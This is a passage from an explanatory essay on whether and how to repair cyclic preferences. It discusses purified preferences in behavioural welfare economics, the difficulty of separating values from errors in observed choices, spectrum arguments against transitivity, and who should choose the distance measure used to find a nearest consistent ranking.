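The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the people Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised, wrote a response. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledged that he didn't fully endorse the economists' approach, but argued that he still relied on the idea of an inner rational agent.

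Others defend purification without assuming an inner rational agent. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) bases it on structural rationality, the coherence that Ravi's beliefs lack, rather than on how a person reasons. In *The precision fallacy*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2026) similarly suggests that purified preferences are most plausibly the ones a person ought to have, given their desires and commitments, whether or not they already have them.

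But Thoma argues that there may be several sets of preferences the person could equally well adopt. In one example, 20 flats are ordered from tacky to tasteful fixtures, with only a tiny difference between each flat and the next. Someone who only wants a tasteful flat is indifferent between any two adjacent flats but prefers the last flat to the first. To be consistent, they must prefer at least one flat to the one before it, but their desire for tastefulness doesn't determine which. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer, from the claim that people ought to have precise preferences, that we can measure their welfare precisely. The person might pick a dividing line just to make choosing easier, while their desire stays as vague as before.

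When economists decide which of someone else's preferences are mistakes, their own values can influence the decision. Thoma gives the example of Thaler and Sunstein, who tend to assume in their work on nudges that shoppers really prefer the healthier option. She also warns against correcting people who aren't harming themselves. Someone who keeps changing their mind between two flats, and loses nothing by it, may not be acting against their interests if neither flat is better for them.

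Economists could avoid this problem by leaving some options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does. Thoma (2020) argues that their framework survives Sugden's criticism. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) also answers Sugden and identifies limits of his alternative, which focuses on people's opportunities. Thoma's other option is for economists to openly add values such as health, under democratic control, and stop claiming that the result reflects only what people want.

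If Thoma is right, Ana can still adopt the ranking A, B, C because it changes her preferences least. But she would be deciding what to prefer, so we shouldn't tell her that we have discovered what she preferred all along.

### Values or errors?

Even if Ana has a true ranking, her choices may not reveal it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that any behaviour fits many combinations of values and errors. A person who always takes A over B might prefer A and choose well, or prefer B and always choose badly. They also argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd combinations are at least as simple as the sensible one.

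The earlier error model has the same problem. If we reverse a ranking and replace the error rate e with 1 − e, the person's preferences are as probable as before. For Ana, the ranking A, B, C with a 10% error rate gives her preferences a probability of 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081, and so does the ranking C, B, A with a 90% error rate. The nearest ranking is the better estimate only because we assumed that people are right more often than wrong.

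That assumption is easy to accept, because people who usually chose the opposite of what they wanted would struggle with everyday life. We could also ask Ana what she values, but her answers are also behaviour, and we would have to assume that they are mostly honest and accurate.

Assuming that people are usually right isn't enough to choose a distance. Errors might be equally common in every pair, more common when a preference is weak, or concentrated in choices that a seller has designed to be confusing. Each possibility calls for different weights. Someone could be right about almost everything and still be wrong most of the time about gambling. We may still be able to learn what people value, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument means that we need assumptions about errors that we can't get from behaviour alone.

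### Could a cycle be correct?

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that some cycles don't need repair because "better than" isn't always transitive. Their best-known examples, called spectrum arguments, connect two very different options through many small steps.

Four years of torture at an intensity of 90 seems worse than two years at an intensity of 100. After 44 steps like this, each making the pain 10% less intense but twice as long, the intensity is about 1, perhaps a mild itch, and the duration is about 35 trillion years. Each step seems to make things worse, so the itch should be worse than the original torture. But many people think that two years of torture is worse than a mild itch of any length. If they are right about that and about each step, the options form a cycle.

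Broome replies that "better than" is transitive because of what comparatives mean, just as "taller than" is. Infante and colleagues report that Hausman agrees about evaluations that take everything into account. Temkin thinks different factors can matter in different comparisons. How long a pain lasts might matter a lot when comparing two severe pains but very little when comparing torture with an itch. If so, "better" may not work like "taller", and appealing to the word's meaning won't persuade him.

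A different reply is that many of the steps don't make things worse. For example, suppose extra time matters less as a pain gets longer, so that

badness = intensity × years / (years + 20).

The first six steps then make things worse, up to a duration of 128 years. The other 38 make things slightly better, because doubling such a long duration adds less badness than the lower intensity removes. The torture scores about 9 for badness and the 35-trillion-year itch about 1. This scale is consistent and has no sudden jumps, but it implies that 256 years of pain can be better than 128 years of only slightly more intense pain, which Temkin and Rachels would find hard to believe.

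This reply defends transitivity but gives little support for choosing the nearest ranking. The spectrum contains 45 judgments, 44 about the steps and one about the two ends. The nearest rankings overturn only one of them, while the scale above overturns 38. If a scale like this is right, most of the person's judgments were wrong in the same way, and the true ranking is far from the nearest ones.

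We could also accept that the itch is worse. Nobody has experienced 35 trillion years of anything, so our intuitions about it may be unreliable. This ranking overturns only the judgment about the two ends, which makes it one of the 45 nearest rankings, but many people feel most sure of that judgment. A third possibility is that the line between torture and mild pain is vague, like the line between tacky and tasteful flats. Somewhere along the spectrum, a step stops making things worse, but nothing determines exactly where.

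Carlsmith gives a more general argument against cycles. Suppose someone prefers W to X, X to Y, Y to Z and Z to W. Compare a coin toss between W and Y with a coin toss between X and Z. The first toss has the better outcome in both pairs if we match W with X and Y with Z, but the second does if we match W with Z and Y with X. Each toss then seems better than the other, which is a contradiction and not just another cycle. To avoid it, someone who accepts cycles has to deny that one gamble is better than another whenever we can match each of its equally likely outcomes with a worse outcome of the other.

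People with cyclic preferences may be willing to deny that they should be consistent, because breaking a cycle can also mean giving up something they value. In Carlsmith's example from population ethics, improving everyone's life and adding people whose lives are worth living makes the world better. Spreading well-being more equally also makes it better, if the total and the average both go up. Together, these principles can take us from a very happy population to a vast one whose lives are barely worth living, which many people think is worse than where we started. To break the cycle, they must give up one of the principles, accept that the vast population is better, or find some other way out. They can't choose between these options by counting the preferences they would have to change, because each counts as one.

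If Temkin and Rachels are right that some cycles are correct, the nearest consistent set gets at least one comparison wrong in each of those cycles. It could still be a practical way to choose when all the options are available, but it wouldn't be a correct account of which options are better.

### Who chooses the distance?

These objections all make the choice of distance more important, though none shows that nearness never matters. Weighting preferences by strength favors what a person feels strongly about, and weighting by confidence favors what they are likely to be right about. Counting every preference equally gives the most influence to principles that apply to many pairs. Each choice of weighting is partly a judgment about what matters in a person's values.

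Deciding that a person's values need fixing can itself be a value judgment. The post *consistencies as meta preferences* describes someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose. They pay to travel in a circle every week, and it makes perfect sense to them.

It seems natural to let people set the penalties by their own standards. A commenter on niplav's draft suggests using a person's preferences about their preferences, which might make it 1.5 times as bad to remove an arrow as to add one. If Ana has a clear and consistent view about the penalties, we can use it. But her view could be inconsistent too, and then we would need another distance to repair it.

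Suppose she is choosing between weighted reversal cost, least squares and the reversal count, and her preferences form another cycle:

- She prefers weighted reversal cost to least squares, with a strength of 3.
- She prefers least squares to the reversal count, with a strength of 5.
- She prefers the reversal count to weighted reversal cost, with a strength of 2.

If we apply each method to this cycle, weighted reversal cost reverses the weakest preference and ranks itself first. Least squares also ranks itself first, with a score of 2/3, compared with 1/3 for weighted reversal cost and −1 for the reversal count. The reversal count gives three tied rankings, including one in which it comes first. We therefore can't choose between the methods by checking which one ranks itself first, and moving up another level could produce the same result.

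The regress sometimes ends. If the strengths were 3, 2 and 1, both weighted reversal cost and least squares would put weighted reversal cost first, although the reversal count would still give a three-way tie. Ana might also reject one of the methods after seeing what it implies for her jobs. But if the methods disagree at every level, she has to choose one without a higher standard to support her choice. Carlsmith warns against leaving such decisions to a process inside us, when we may have to make them ourselves.

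Someone who chooses the distance measure for another person needs a better justification than the measure's mathematical properties. They should at least tell her which of her preferences she would keep under another reasonable measure, so that she can object to the choice of method as well as to the ranking.

She might also prefer not to resolve the cycle at all. Michael Aird, who helped propose the method for removing circulating preferences on a map, was agnostic about whether to look for a consistent version of someone's preferences or accept the cyclic ones and fulfil them as well as possible. One critic objected that a single utility function reduces morality to one dimension. Aird replied that such a function can still reflect many values and how they interact, though he agreed that making them consistent may lose some of this complexity. The critic answered that the function still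 requires an exact number for how much a five-year-old's life is worth compared with an 80-year-old's.

Even if Ana accepts her cycle, she still has to make a decision while all three jobs are open, because whichever she takes, she prefers another. But if job B is no longer available, she can take C, which she prefers to A, without resolving the rest of the cycle. If she had already adopted the ranking A, B, C, she would take A instead.
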